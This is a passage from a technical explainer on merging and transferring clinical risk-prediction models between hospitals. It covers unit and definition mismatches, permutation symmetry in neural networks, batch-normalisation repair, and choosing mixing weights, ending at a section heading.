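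W′ₜ = Σ αᵢ(Wᵢ ⊙ F) − λ(bₜ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ)

F has one number per input, near 1 to keep the input and near 0 to suppress it, and ⊙ means multiplying position by position. The b's are biases, the constants a model adds to its weighted sums (the intercept in a regression). The last term is meant to keep the target model's bias close to the average of the source models' biases, and λ sets how strongly.

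The filter works for a logistic regression, but the hospital has to re-estimate the intercept after the filter removes an input. For example, if the merged model has a lactate coefficient of 0.36, removing lactate lowers the log-odds by 0.72 for a patient with a lactate of 2. In a neural network, the filter applies only to the first layer, where each column of parameters corresponds to one input. The paper also indexes F inconsistently, by input in one sentence and by source model in another.

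The bias term is not well formed. In the 21-parameter network, the middle layer has a table of 12 multipliers and a list of four constants, and subtracting the list from the table is undefined. In a regression the bias is a single number, so software will subtract the term from every coefficient without an error message. Suppose the sources are the two invented hospitals, with intercepts of −2.0 and −1.0, the target's intercept is −2.5, and λ is 0.1. The term equals 0.1 × (−2.5 + 1.5) = −0.1, and subtracting it raises the age coefficient from 0.34 to 0.44 and the lactate coefficient from 0.36 to 0.46. A lower baseline risk would therefore increase the risk the model attributes to age and lactate. If the hospital measured lactate in milligrams per decilitre, the lactate coefficient would be 0.04, and subtracting the same term would more than triple it.

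The formula also needs bₜ, the bias of a model that doesn't exist yet. And a penalty belongs in the loss that training reduces, not in an assignment. A repaired version would merge the multipliers and the biases separately and then fine-tune on local patients with this loss:

total loss = local prediction error + λ × ‖bₜ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ‖²

In the repaired penalty, the double bars stand for the length of the difference, so a larger λ pulls the target's bias towards the source average, as the authors intended. In the published formula, a larger λ only pushes the multipliers further from their merged values. Even the repaired penalty may be a bad idea for the output bias, which is what a hospital most needs to change when the outcome is more or less common there than at the source hospitals.

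Komolafe and colleagues searched PubMed for papers from 2020 to 2025 and selected 18. They found that most did not report their coefficients and said little about how they had prepared the data. Their only result is a list of the ten inputs that the papers most often treated as important. They did not apply either formula or train a merged model, so the gains in accuracy and generalisation that they expect are untested.

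### Obtaining the parameters

This is not limited to sepsis papers. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 268 studies that developed a model and appeared in five leading radiology journals in 2022. Readers could obtain the model from 73.3% of the studies that used regression, but from only 13 of the 113 (11.5%) that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). One other deep-learning team offered its networks under a sharing agreement that limited their use. A hospital would have to check that such an agreement lets it alter the model and use it on patients.

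The figure for regression is generous because Lee and colleagues accepted a list of odds ratios, which may come without an intercept. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard to 106 regression models in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They found a full published equation for 20 models, part of one for 44, and none for 42. If only the intercept is missing, a hospital can average the coefficients and estimate the intercept from its own patients, but a missing coefficient is harder to replace.

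A model's parameters are also of little use without the steps that prepare its inputs. Lee and colleagues found that 39.9% of all studies had an available model, but this fell to 23.5% when they counted only models whose input preparation relied on open-source software.

If a source hospital will return predictions but not parameters, the fallback is an ensemble, which combines the models' predictions instead of their weights. *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021) used several intensive-care databases and pooled the predictions of models trained at different sites. The average AUROC was 0.761 at hospitals that were new to the models.

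### Same inputs, units and scaling

Some laboratories report lactate in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and others in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which gives a number about nine times larger. Hospital B's coefficient of 0.50 per mmol/L is equivalent to 0.056 per mg/dL. If the target site overlooks the difference and merges 0.056 with hospital A's 0.30, with shares of 0.3 for B and 0.7 for A, the lactate coefficient is 0.23 instead of 0.36. The 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 then has a predicted risk of 39% instead of 52%. The output doesn't look wrong, but there is a clue in the source models, where B's lactate coefficient is less than a fifth of A's.

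Differences in scaling cause the same problem but are harder to notice. Many models standardise each input by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so their coefficients are per standard deviation, which differs between hospitals. If the source hospital publishes both figures, the coefficients can be converted exactly to the original units. A coefficient w for an input with average m and standard deviation s becomes w/s, and the intercept changes by −wm/s. For example, if lactate has a coefficient of 0.60, an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient becomes 0.30 per millimole and the intercept falls by 0.60. The same conversion works on the first layer of a neural network. Without the source hospital's figures, merging the models combines coefficients that are on different scales.

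If one source model lacks an input that the others use, entering a zero for its coefficient distorts the merged model. For example, if hospital B's model had no lactate input, its age coefficient would probably have absorbed part of lactate's effect, so the merged model would give too little weight to lactate and too much to age. The clean solution is for every source hospital to refit its model on the shared inputs, which requires its cooperation.

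Matching names and units may not be enough. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* cautions that a model trained on results from one laboratory method may do worse on another method's results, even for the same test in the same unit. Standard codes can also be missing or wrong. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) cites studies in which 6% to 19% of laboratory tests had no accurate match in LOINC, the usual catalogue of test codes. *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* examined the 200 most common laboratory results and medications at three organisations and found wrong mappings and records with empty codes.

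A hospital can catch most of these errors by comparing each input's median, spread and share of missing values with the source's published figures, and by running each source model alone on local patients. If a model scores near 0.5, as the Boston mortality model did in Amsterdam, a unit or scaling error is worth ruling out before attributing the score to differences between the patients.

### Same outcome definition

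In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one model in the background at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. They scored its predictions for 198,494 hospital visits against three established definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
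| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 cases, yet its AUROC was higher for SEP-1. A good AUROC therefore does not prove that a source model uses the same sepsis definition as the target hospital. The mismatch appears in the number of predicted cases. A model with well-calibrated Sepsis-3 risks would predict about two and a half times as many cases as a hospital counts under SEP-1. Merging a Sepsis-3 model with a SEP-1 model gives risks that fit neither definition. Re-estimating the intercept corrects the total number of predicted cases but not the coefficients.

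Even studies that all use the Sepsis-3 definition can label cases differently, because it doesn't fix the moment when sepsis begins. Researchers use the time when organ function worsens, the time when clinicians suspect infection, or the earlier of the two. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tried all three on one Boston database and found between 867 and 2,178 cases. A model built from decision trees had AUROCs of 0.832, 0.869 and 0.829. The choice of definition changed the AUROC by up to 6 points, slightly more than the choice among three types of model did. Much of the gap arose because patients who developed sepsis within four hours of admission were excluded, and each definition excluded different patients. When the same strict exclusions were applied to all three, the AUROC of 0.869 fell to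 0.851.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* sensibly concludes that these definitions are different prediction targets. Komolafe and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis studies define the condition differently, but their formulas don't correct for this. A formula applied to already trained parameters could do little to correct for it, because the definition has shaped every coefficient. The source hospital would have to relabel its patients and retrain its model.

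### Same architecture

Architecture means the type of model, the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the functions between layers. A three-parameter regression and a 21-parameter network can't be averaged because their weights don't correspond one to one. Software usually stops with an error at a mismatch like this, so it is the easiest to notice. Differences that leave the weight arrays the same shape, such as a different nonlinear function or an LSTM that reads 24 hours of data instead of 48, are more dangerous because they may not cause an error.

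The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested, made by the health-record software vendor Epic, shows how an update can rule out merging. Version 1 is a regression with fixed coefficients. Version 2 is a set of decision trees that each health system trains on its own patients, so two hospitals that use it can average their models' predictions but can't merge the models.

### Why two identical networks can average to nonsense

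Two networks can pass every check so far, and even give identical predictions, but still produce a useless average. For example, suppose models A and B each have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two middle units that turn negative values into zero. Model A has middle-layer parameters [[1,0],[0,1]] and output parameters [1,−1], so its first unit passes on x₁, its second passes on x₂, and the output is the first minus the second. Model B has the same units in swapped order, so its parameters are [[0,1],[1,0]] and [−1,1].

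For a patient with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, model A computes 3 − 1 = 2 and model B computes −1 + 3 = 2, so both predict log-odds of 2, a risk of 88%. Averaging their parameters gives [[0.5,0.5],[0.5,0.5]] in the middle layer and [0,0] in the output layer. Both middle-layer units compute 2 for this patient, but the output layer multiplies each by zero. The averaged model therefore gives every patient log-odds of 0, a risk of 50%, and its AUROC is 0.5.

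This is permutation symmetry. Reordering the units of a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as the next layer's parameters follow the same order. In matrix form, with P as the reordering:

W₁′ = PW₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

Four units have 24 possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image network. The random starting values and the order of the training data determine which unit learns what, so two hospitals that train separately from random values will almost never end up with their units in the same order. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem because each coefficient belongs to a named input.

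Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier, the largest rise in error along the straight line between two models:

barrier = max over α of [L((1−α)θ_A + αθ_B) − (1−α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)]

L is the error on a fixed set of patients. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, meaning that every mixture of them works about as well as the originals. A hospital can test this by merging two models with the second model's share set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and checking whether the error on local patients rises for the mixtures in between.

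### What a shared pretrained start changes

If both hospitals fine-tune the same pretrained model, its units already respond to particular features, and training in small steps mostly preserves this. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet parameters had no barrier between them, while two trained from random values had a clear one, even when both started from the same random values. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical features, the fine-tuned pair scored 0.82 in an early block of layers, and the pair trained from random values scored 0.009.

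The fine-tuned pair's similarity fell to 0.16 in the last block, and the final layers of models from different hospitals may differ even more. Both networks had also learned from the same X-rays, whereas two hospitals would train on different ones. Starting from the same pretrained model also doesn't guarantee that models can be combined. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model could end up in a few separate groups. According to a matching method, their units were already in the same order, so reordering them would probably not have joined the groups, though the method may have missed an order that would. The hump test is therefore worth running even when the source models started from the same pretrained model.

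### Matching units after the fact

If two networks did not start training from the same weights, a hospital can try to reorder one network's units to match the other's. Ainsworth and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Activation matching runs the same patients' data through both networks and pairs units that respond alike. Weight matching needs no patient data and pairs units whose incoming and outgoing parameters are similar. Because reordering one layer changes the best match for the next, weight matching goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairing stops changing. This usually takes seconds to minutes. In the two-unit example, it pairs A's first unit with B's second, and the average of the two models is then exactly model A.

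Weight matching removed the barrier between wide image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but not between networks of ordinary width. The test most like combining models from two hospitals used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One network learned mostly from half of the classes and the other mostly from the rest. On the combined test set, the merged network had a lower loss than either network, but it was not more accurate than both. An ensemble and a network trained on all the data did better than the merged network.

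A newer method, from Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai's *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), instead looks for an order in which each network's signals pass through the other's parameters with little effect, so that both computations can run side by side. The table gives test accuracy in percent for pairs of networks trained on the same images. The new method's scores come from the version that needs no data.

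| Network and images | Original networks | Plain average | Weight matching | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| Wide ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| Very wide ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |

Ito and colleagues also merged networks trained on different data, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Weight matching was less accurate than plain averaging in every such test, while the new method came close to an ensemble and once beat it, at 83.3% against 79.5%. These results matter for hospitals because their data always differ, but digits and clothing differ much more than two groups of patients do, and none of the tests used medical data. Very wide networks can be averaged well without matching, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) also notes, but the simple networks in that paper had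 8,192 units per layer, far more than models of routine hospital records usually have.

### Normalisation statistics

Averaging matched units also reduces the variance of their outputs. When two matched units have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times the original. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) found that ρ is typically about 0.4, so the first layer of the merged network loses about 30% of its variance. The loss grows with depth. By the last layer of a 35-layer network, the outputs hardly varied, so the network could barely tell one input from another. The paper calls this variance collapse.

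Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, makes merged models less accurate. It rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread, using the current batch of patients during training and stored statistics afterwards. After a merge, the stored statistics no longer match the units' values. In one pair of matched networks, the merged version had an accuracy of 32.3%, which rose to 94.4% when the statistics were recomputed. Merged networks with layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics from each patient's own values, had an accuracy of 90.3% before the correction and 93.2% after it.

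Averaging the stored figures from different hospitals also gives the wrong answer, a problem that *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) describes in federated learning. Suppose a unit has an average of 0 at one hospital and 4 at another, with a variance of 1 at both. The averaged variance is 1, but the variance across all patients is 5 because the hospitals' averages differ.

The fix is to run patient data through the merged network and record new figures. Jordan and colleagues found that about 5,000 training examples were enough. The target site can use its own records without knowing the patients' outcomes, but a small hospital may not have that many records, and figures from a few hundred patients will be noisier. The correction also works less well on harder tasks. For two ResNet50 networks trained separately on ImageNet, it raised the merged network's accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, still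 about 20 percentage points below the original networks.

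## Setting the mixing coefficients when populations differ

Once the source models pass these checks, the new hospital has to choose the mixing coefficients. A large source hospital can estimate a model weight precisely, but its patients may have slightly different risks, which would bias the estimate for the new hospital. The new hospital's own estimate avoids this bias but is noisy because it comes from few patients. The best mixing coefficients balance the bias against the noise.

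### The best share for one coefficient

Suppose a small target hospital and a large source hospital have each estimated the lactate coefficient of a logistic regression. With a new sample of patients either estimate would come out a little different, and its variance is the average squared size of these chance errors. Call the local variance v₀, the source variance v₁, and the gap between the two hospitals' true coefficients d. If the source gets a share of α and the local estimate gets 1 − α, the merged coefficient has an expected squared error of

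error = (1 − α)²v₀ + α²v₁ + α²d²

The first two terms are chance errors, which add up because the estimates come from different patients. The third is the squared bias. The merged coefficient takes on a fraction α of the gap, however many patients the source has. The error is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − α)v₀ + 2α(v₁ + d²) = 0, so α = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁ + d²)

If v₀ = 0.04 and v₁ = 0.0025, the typical chance errors are 0.2 and 0.05, as they would be if the source had about 16 times as many patients. If the true coefficient is 0.30 locally and 0.40 at the source, d is 0.1 and the best share for the source is 0.04 / 0.0525 = 0.76. The expected squared error is then 0.0095, less than a quarter of the local estimate's 0.04. If d is 0.4, the best share falls to 0.20 and the error is 0.032, only a fifth below the local estimate's. A hospital that kept the share at 0.76 would have an error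 of 0.097, more than twice that of its own estimate, which is an example of negative transfer.

| Share given to the source | Error if d = 0.1 | Error if d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (local estimate alone) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.20 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| 0.76 | 0.0095 | 0.097 |
| 0.94 (the best share if d were 0) | 0.011 | 0.144 |
| 1 (source estimate alone) | 0.0125 | 0.163 |

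The error is a parabola in α, so giving the source estimate more than twice its best share makes the error larger than using the local estimate alone. That limit is 0.40 for d = 0.4. For d = 0.1 it is above 1, so even the source estimate alone has a smaller error than the local one.

More source patients help only up to a point. If the source had unlimited data and d were 0.1, the error would fall only from 0.0095 to 0.008. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) proves a similar limit for a class of yes-or-no predictions. A source with m patients is worth about s²/(1/m + τ²) target patients, where s is the strength of the signal it shares with the target and τ measures how far its decision rule may tilt away from the target's. As m grows, 1/m vanishes but τ² remains, because extra source records give no information about how the source relates to the target.

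### Sources whose gaps cancel

Averaging sources can give a more accurate estimate than any one of them if their errors have opposite signs. Suppose the target's true lactate coefficient is 0.50 and two sources, each with a variance of 0.0025, have true coefficients of 0.80 and 0.20. Each source alone has an expected squared error of 0.0925, and the best blend of one source with the local estimate reduces this to 0.028. The plain average of the two sources has an error of 0.00125, because their gaps of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel.

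If the sources' coefficients are 0.70 and 0.90, their average is 0.3 too high and has an error of 0.091, while the closer source alone has an error of 0.0425. A weighted average lies between its sources, so when they are all too high or all too low, its bias can't be smaller than that of the closest source. Averaging can still reduce the error a little by lowering the variance. If two sources are both at 0.80, their average has an error of 0.091, compared with 0.0925 for either one alone.

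A real model has many coefficients, but each source usually gets a single share that applies to all of them, so gaps that cancel for lactate may add up for age. Each model can be treated as a point with one coordinate per coefficient. Merging two models can give any point on the line between them, and merging three can give any point in the triangle they form. *Sufficiency-Principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes individual similarity, where single sources lie close to the target, from combinatorial similarity, where only a combination does. A hospital can't tell which case it is in without local outcomes, because the signs of the gaps depend on its own true coefficients.

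### Five rules for choosing shares

| Rule | What it assumes | Target data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The sources are about equally good, or their gaps cancel | None |
| Shares by sample size | There are no gaps, and every patient is equally informative | None |
| Shares by precision (1/variance) | There are no gaps | None |
| Shares by similarity to the target | Sources that look like the target have small gaps | Inputs, sometimes outcomes too |
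| Shares by loss on held-out target patients | There are enough patients to tell good shares from bad | Inputs and outcomes |

Equal shares are hard to beat. *Forecast combinations*, a review of over 50 years of research (2022), discusses the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that a plain average of several forecasts often does better than an average with carefully estimated shares. The usual explanation is that estimating the shares adds error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives the clearest case, in which the best share is one half and any attempt to estimate it can only make the forecast worse. This supports giving equal shares to sources of similar quality, but not giving a source as much weight as the local model, which in the table above raises the error from 0.040 to 0.051 when d is 0.4.

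Sample size is a poor basis for setting mixing coefficients when the outcome is rare. Suppose one source has 10,000 patients and 50 deaths, and another has 2,000 patients and 200 deaths. Weighting by sample size gives the first source a share of 83%. In a logistic regression, the information about a regression coefficient grows roughly with n × p × (1 − p), where p is the death rate, so weighting by precision would give the first source only 22%. Published confidence intervals are enough to calculate each regression coefficient's precision.

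For linear regression, the precision rule can exactly reproduce the model that training on pooled data would give. In the method of Zhang, Liu and Zhang, each hospital sends its coefficients and a matrix that summarises how its inputs vary together, and the matrices are used to weight the coefficients. With ten inputs, each hospital sends 110 numbers and no patient records. For logistic regression, the result is only approximate.

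Similarity rules give larger shares to sources that resemble the target. *Enhancing Inference for Small Cohorts via Transfer Learning and Weighted Integration* (Guha, Xu and Li, 2025) weights each source patient by how much more common such patients are at the target than at the source. It then makes each source's share proportional to its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. A source very unlike the target has a small effective sample size because a few of its patients carry most of the weight.

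They applied the method to 6,966 American intensive-care patients with lung sepsis, only 408 of them from the Northeast, the target region. The Midwest had 3,312 patients and the West 1,695, but their shares of the combined estimate were similar, at 36.2% and 32.6%. The South's share was 22.9% and the Northeast's 8.3%. The standard error (the typical chance error) of the Northeast's estimated average lactate fell from 0.16 with Northeast patients alone to 0.08 when the regions were combined. The method estimates averages, not the parameters of a prediction model, and it needs patient records from every region as well as outcomes from the target.

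A hospital can choose the shares that minimize prediction error on held-out local patients. This is often called stacking when it combines predictions. Merging logistic regressions is the same as averaging their log-odds, so the hospital can find the shares by fitting a small regression whose inputs are the source models' log-odds for its own patients. Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017), in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, use stacked regression to recalibrate and combine several clinical models at once. Of the five rules, this is the only one that directly tests whether a mixture works locally, but it needs the most data. The systematic review *Integrating Machine Learning into Statistical Methods in Disease Risk Prediction Modeling* also found that stacking required a relatively large amount of training data.

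If the new hospital has no outcome data, the mixing coefficients can be set using outcomes from the source hospitals. *Multi-source domain adaptation for regression* (Wu, Parmigiani and Ren, 2023) uses each source model to predict outcomes for patients from all the sources, then chooses the coefficients that best reproduce the true outcomes. This favours models that work across the source hospitals, whether or not the new hospital resembles them, so the paper also tests weighting each model by how well it can be adapted to the new hospital's inputs. These methods predicted cholesterol from gut bacteria better than the usual ones, but they needed the source hospitals' records.

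### What each kind of shift implies

Under pure covariate shift, if the model has the right form, the gap is zero and the precision rule is the right one. Reducing a source's share because its patients are older would then discard information, perhaps about the ages the new hospital lacks. If the form is wrong, such as a straight line where risk curves, the best line differs between a young population and an old one. The gaps then reappear, and patient similarity becomes a sensible guide for setting the coefficients.

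Under pure prevalence shift, only the intercept differs, so the hospital can set the shares for the other coefficients as if there were no shift. It should correct each source's intercept before comparing losses. Otherwise, a source with good coefficients but a different death rate will have a high loss and get too small a share.

The d² term matters most under concept shift, which a hospital can detect only from local outcomes. Two hospitals may have identical patients but prescribe donepezil at different stages of dementia, so a similarity rule that compares only inputs could give the largest share to a source with the wrong donepezil coefficient. In a regression, the new hospital can use a separate share for each coefficient, taking the age coefficient mostly from the sources and the donepezil coefficient from its own data. It should then refit or at least check the combined model, because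 the coefficients of correlated inputs depend on one another.

One share per source can also be right for some patients and wrong for others. Chen and Feng show this for pooled training, where the share sets how much the source's patients count. In their example, the target's data favour one label for a certain type of patient with a strength of 0.2, and the source's data favour the opposite label with a strength of 0.3. The mixture keeps the target's label only while the source's share is below 0.4. This threshold varies by type of patient, depending on how common the type is at each site and how clear-cut its outcomes are. Even with a source share of one third, the mixture takes the source's label for patients who are three times as common there as at the target, if the two sites' evidence is equally strong and favours opposite labels.

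### What recent theory proves

The formula for α also holds for pooled training, under some conditions. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) weights each source patient relative to a local one and derives the best weight. In the example above, the best weight is 1/5 when d is 0.1 and 1/65 when d is 0.4. Because the source has 16 times as many patients, its total shares are again 0.76 and 0.20. The paper also proves that a hospital that can adjust the weights should use all of the source's records. Discarding some of them to limit the source's influence reduces precision without any benefit.

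For several sources, their method first divides the weight among the sources to minimise the sum of the variance and the squared gap, which lets opposite gaps cancel. It then sets the weight of this blend relative to the local data. In the example with gaps of +0.3 and −0.3, each source gets half of the blend, and the blend gets 97% of the total weight. The proofs assume that every site follows the same form of model, that samples are large, and that the gaps are at most about as large as the chance error of the local estimate. The true gaps are unknown, so the practical algorithm trains on local data first, then estimates the gaps and updates the mixing weights as training continues. With ten examples per category, it beat strong competing methods by 1.3% and 1.4% on two image datasets. The researchers did not test it on patients.

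Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, suits models with many inputs that each have a small effect. Zhang and Li, in *Transfer Learning for Ridge Regression with Random Coefficients*, derive the best blend of ridge models from a target and several sources. Each model's share depends on how strongly the effects are correlated across sites. A source gets no share if its effects are uncorrelated with those of the target and the useful sources. If all sites have the same effects, noise level and number of patients, their models get equal shares. The theory assumes a continuous outcome, a number of inputs comparable to the number of patients, and effects that behave like random draws. It also treats the correlations as known, though in practice they have to be estimated.

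Zhang and Li tested two ways of setting the shares, one that minimises the error of the model's coefficients and one that minimises the prediction error. They used three studies that predicted colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, age, sex and body mass index, and each study served in turn as the target. The figures are AUROCs, and each person's score comes from a model fitted without that person.

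| Target study | People | Local model | Pooled training | Shares for coefficients | Shares for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zackular | 83 | 0.546 | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.906 |
| Zeller | 127 | 0.727 | 0.754 | 0.826 | 0.928 |
| Baxter | 488 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.788 | 0.927 |

Pooled training improved results for the two smaller studies and slightly worsened them for the largest. Both blends beat the local model in every study. The gains are surprisingly large for such small studies, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

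The gains were much smaller in a test on blood lipids, which used genetic data from about 12,000 people and models of other lipids instead of models from other hospitals. With 5,000 genetic variants, the squared error fell from 0.951 to 0.832 for HDL cholesterol, but only from 0.923 to 0.915 for LDL cholesterol.

Prediction-based shares did best on the cancer data, but they are less robust to changes in the patient population. In simulations of new patients whose inputs had a different average or weaker correlations, they lost much of their advantage, while the coefficient-based shares still beat the local model. Minimising the coefficient error is the same as minimising the worst prediction error over all patient populations whose inputs have a given overall size. The coefficient-based shares are therefore the better choice for a hospital that expects its patient mix to change.

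Zhang, Liu and Zhang deal with the case where a hospital doesn't know which sources are helpful. Their method for linear regression, Trans-MAI, ranks the sources by the distance between their coefficients and the local ones. It then fits one model to the target alone, one to the target and the nearest source, one to the target and the two nearest, and so on. The final model is a weighted average of these, with shares that minimise the sum of three terms:

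- the prediction error of the averaged model on the target patients;
- the average prediction error of the candidate models taken one by one, which counts against a poor candidate even if its errors cancel with another's;
- a penalty that is smaller for candidates with more patients or better coverage of the target's inputs.

As the target sample grows, the shares of unhelpful groups shrink to zero and the largest helpful group gets nearly all the weight. This is the "sufficiency" in the title, meaning that the method uses as much helpful data as it can. The proof requires the gaps of the helpful groups to be small, at most about the size of the local chance error, and much smaller than those of the unhelpful groups. If the second term has little or no weight, the unhelpful gaps must also point in broadly the same direction. Otherwise the gaps can cancel out, and the unhelpful groups can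 keep their shares. A companion method, Trans-MAC, uses this cancellation deliberately, but it needs raw records from the best group. Tests of the methods used simulated data and Beijing rents.

### Why a share must be able to reach zero

The formula for a single source never gives a share of exactly zero, but any positive share can add a lot of bias if the gap is large. Suppose one of five sources has a gap of 2, perhaps because of an undetected unit error, and the others have none. Equal shares give the merged coefficient a bias of 0.4, as bad as the source in the earlier example. Even a 5% share leaves a bias of 0.1. Small shares also add up, so ten useless sources with 3% each would take 30% of the total.

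Dividing each similarity score by the total to get the shares never removes a source completely. Minimising the loss with shares that can't be negative and must sum to one often does, because the minimum tends to lie on the edge of the allowed region, where at least one share is zero. Trans-GLM, a method for regression models, screens out sources before combining the rest. The local model should also be a candidate, because otherwise the sources' shares have to sum to one even if every source is bad.

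Chen and Feng's selector has a fallback of this kind. It uses the estimated strength of the source to build a candidate model, tests the candidate's decisions on separate target patients, and returns to the local model if the candidate fails. Under their assumptions about the target, its error bound is close to that of local training, whatever the source. The drawback is that the hospital has to set aside target patients for the check.

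With few target patients, the shares are unreliable because the hospital has to estimate d, the true gap, from the difference between the source's coefficient and its own. In the running example, the typical chance error of that difference is √(0.04 + 0.0025) = 0.21. If the true gap is 0.1, the observed difference will usually fall between −0.3 and 0.5. If the true gap is 0.4, the observed difference will fall between −0.1 and 0.1 about once in 15 times, and the formula will then suggest a share of at least 0.76 instead of 0.20. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes the same problem in forecasting, where estimated shares are often further from the best ones than equal shares are.

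Estimating the share from the data still limits the error. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) analyses one rule for doing this and shows that, for independent estimates, the rule's expected squared error is at most 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate, however large the bias of the other. In the example, that limit is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the unbiased estimate alone. With a fixed share of 0.76, the error has no such limit, and it is 0.58 when the gap is 1.

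Shares based on held-out loss have the same weakness. A hospital with as few cases as Bedfordshire had in its COVID-19 test set can't rank two sources whose true AUROCs differ by 0.02, let alone learn separate shares for five. It would do better to exclude any sources that fail badly on local patients and fix the shares among the rest in advance, equally or by precision. It can then use its own outcomes to estimate only how much weight to give the local model relative to the blend.

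## Combining regression models and correcting them locally

A hospital that combines regression models can learn a small correction to each coefficient from its own patients, instead of choosing a separate share for each coefficient. The main methods differ in when they make this correction and in what the source hospitals must provide.

| Method | How it combines and corrects | What leaves each source hospital |
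|---|---|---|
| Trans-GLM | Fits one shared model, then corrects it for the target | Patient records |
| Clustered Trans-GLM | Corrects the shared model for a group of similar hospitals, then for the target | Patient records |
| Q-aggregation | Averages several Trans-GLM models built from different sets of sources | Patient records |
| COMMUTE | Corrects each source model for the target, then combines them | Parameters, once |
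| Consensus modelling | A large and a small hospital refine one model together | A model, several times |

### Choosing the sources

Trans-GLM comes from Tian and Feng's *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2021). Generalized linear models are a family that includes linear and logistic regression, and "high-dimensional" means that a model has many inputs for the number of patients, as when every diagnosis code is an input. The method first tests each source on target patients:

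1. Split the target patients into three equal groups.
2. Fit a local model on two groups and measure its loss on the third. Do this three times, so that each group serves once as the test, and average the results to get L₀.
3. Repeat this for each source k, adding all of its patients to the two training groups, to get Lₖ.
4. Keep source k if Lₖ − L₀ ≤ C₀ × max(σ, 0.01).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the local model's three losses, and C₀ is a constant that the user chooses. If the local losses are 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54, then L₀ is 0.50 and σ is 0.04. With C₀ = 1, the rule keeps a source with a loss of 0.53 and drops one with 0.60. It accepts sources that do slightly worse than local data alone, which makes sense because the later correction can repair a small gap.

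The rule tests sources one at a time, so it can reject two sources whose gaps would cancel.

Yin, Jin and colleagues found C₀ hard to set, so in *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning* (2026) they replaced it with a two-step selection. They first keep every source that does not raise the loss, then add the remaining sources in order of loss until the next one no longer improves on the local model.

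### The shared model and the correction

Trans-GLM then fits a shared model ŵ to the patients of the target and all the chosen sources together, N patients in total. Finally, it estimates a correction δ̂ from the n₀ target patients alone:

ŵ = the w that minimises: average loss of w on all N patients + λ₁‖w‖₁

δ̂ = the δ that minimises: average loss of ŵ + δ on the n₀ target patients + λ₂‖δ‖₁

final coefficients = ŵ + δ̂

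For logistic regression, the loss for one patient is log(1 + e^z) − yz, where z is the model's log-odds and y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries inside them. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Each λ controls the strength of a penalty, and cross-validation is a common way to choose it.

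Without the penalty, pooling the patients amounts roughly to merging the hospitals' own models with shares by precision.

The formulas give all hospitals the same intercept. If one hospital has a much higher case rate than the others and also records a certain diagnosis more often, the shared model's coefficient for that diagnosis may partly reflect the hospital's higher rate. The correction then has to fix that coefficient as well as adjust the intercept.

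Only fitting the shared model ŵ requires the sources' records, so a hospital that has only the sources' published coefficients could use the merged model from the earlier sections in place of ŵ and learn δ from its own patients. Tian and Feng's guarantees do not cover this substitution, because they assume that ŵ comes from pooled records.

### Why the correction needs few patients

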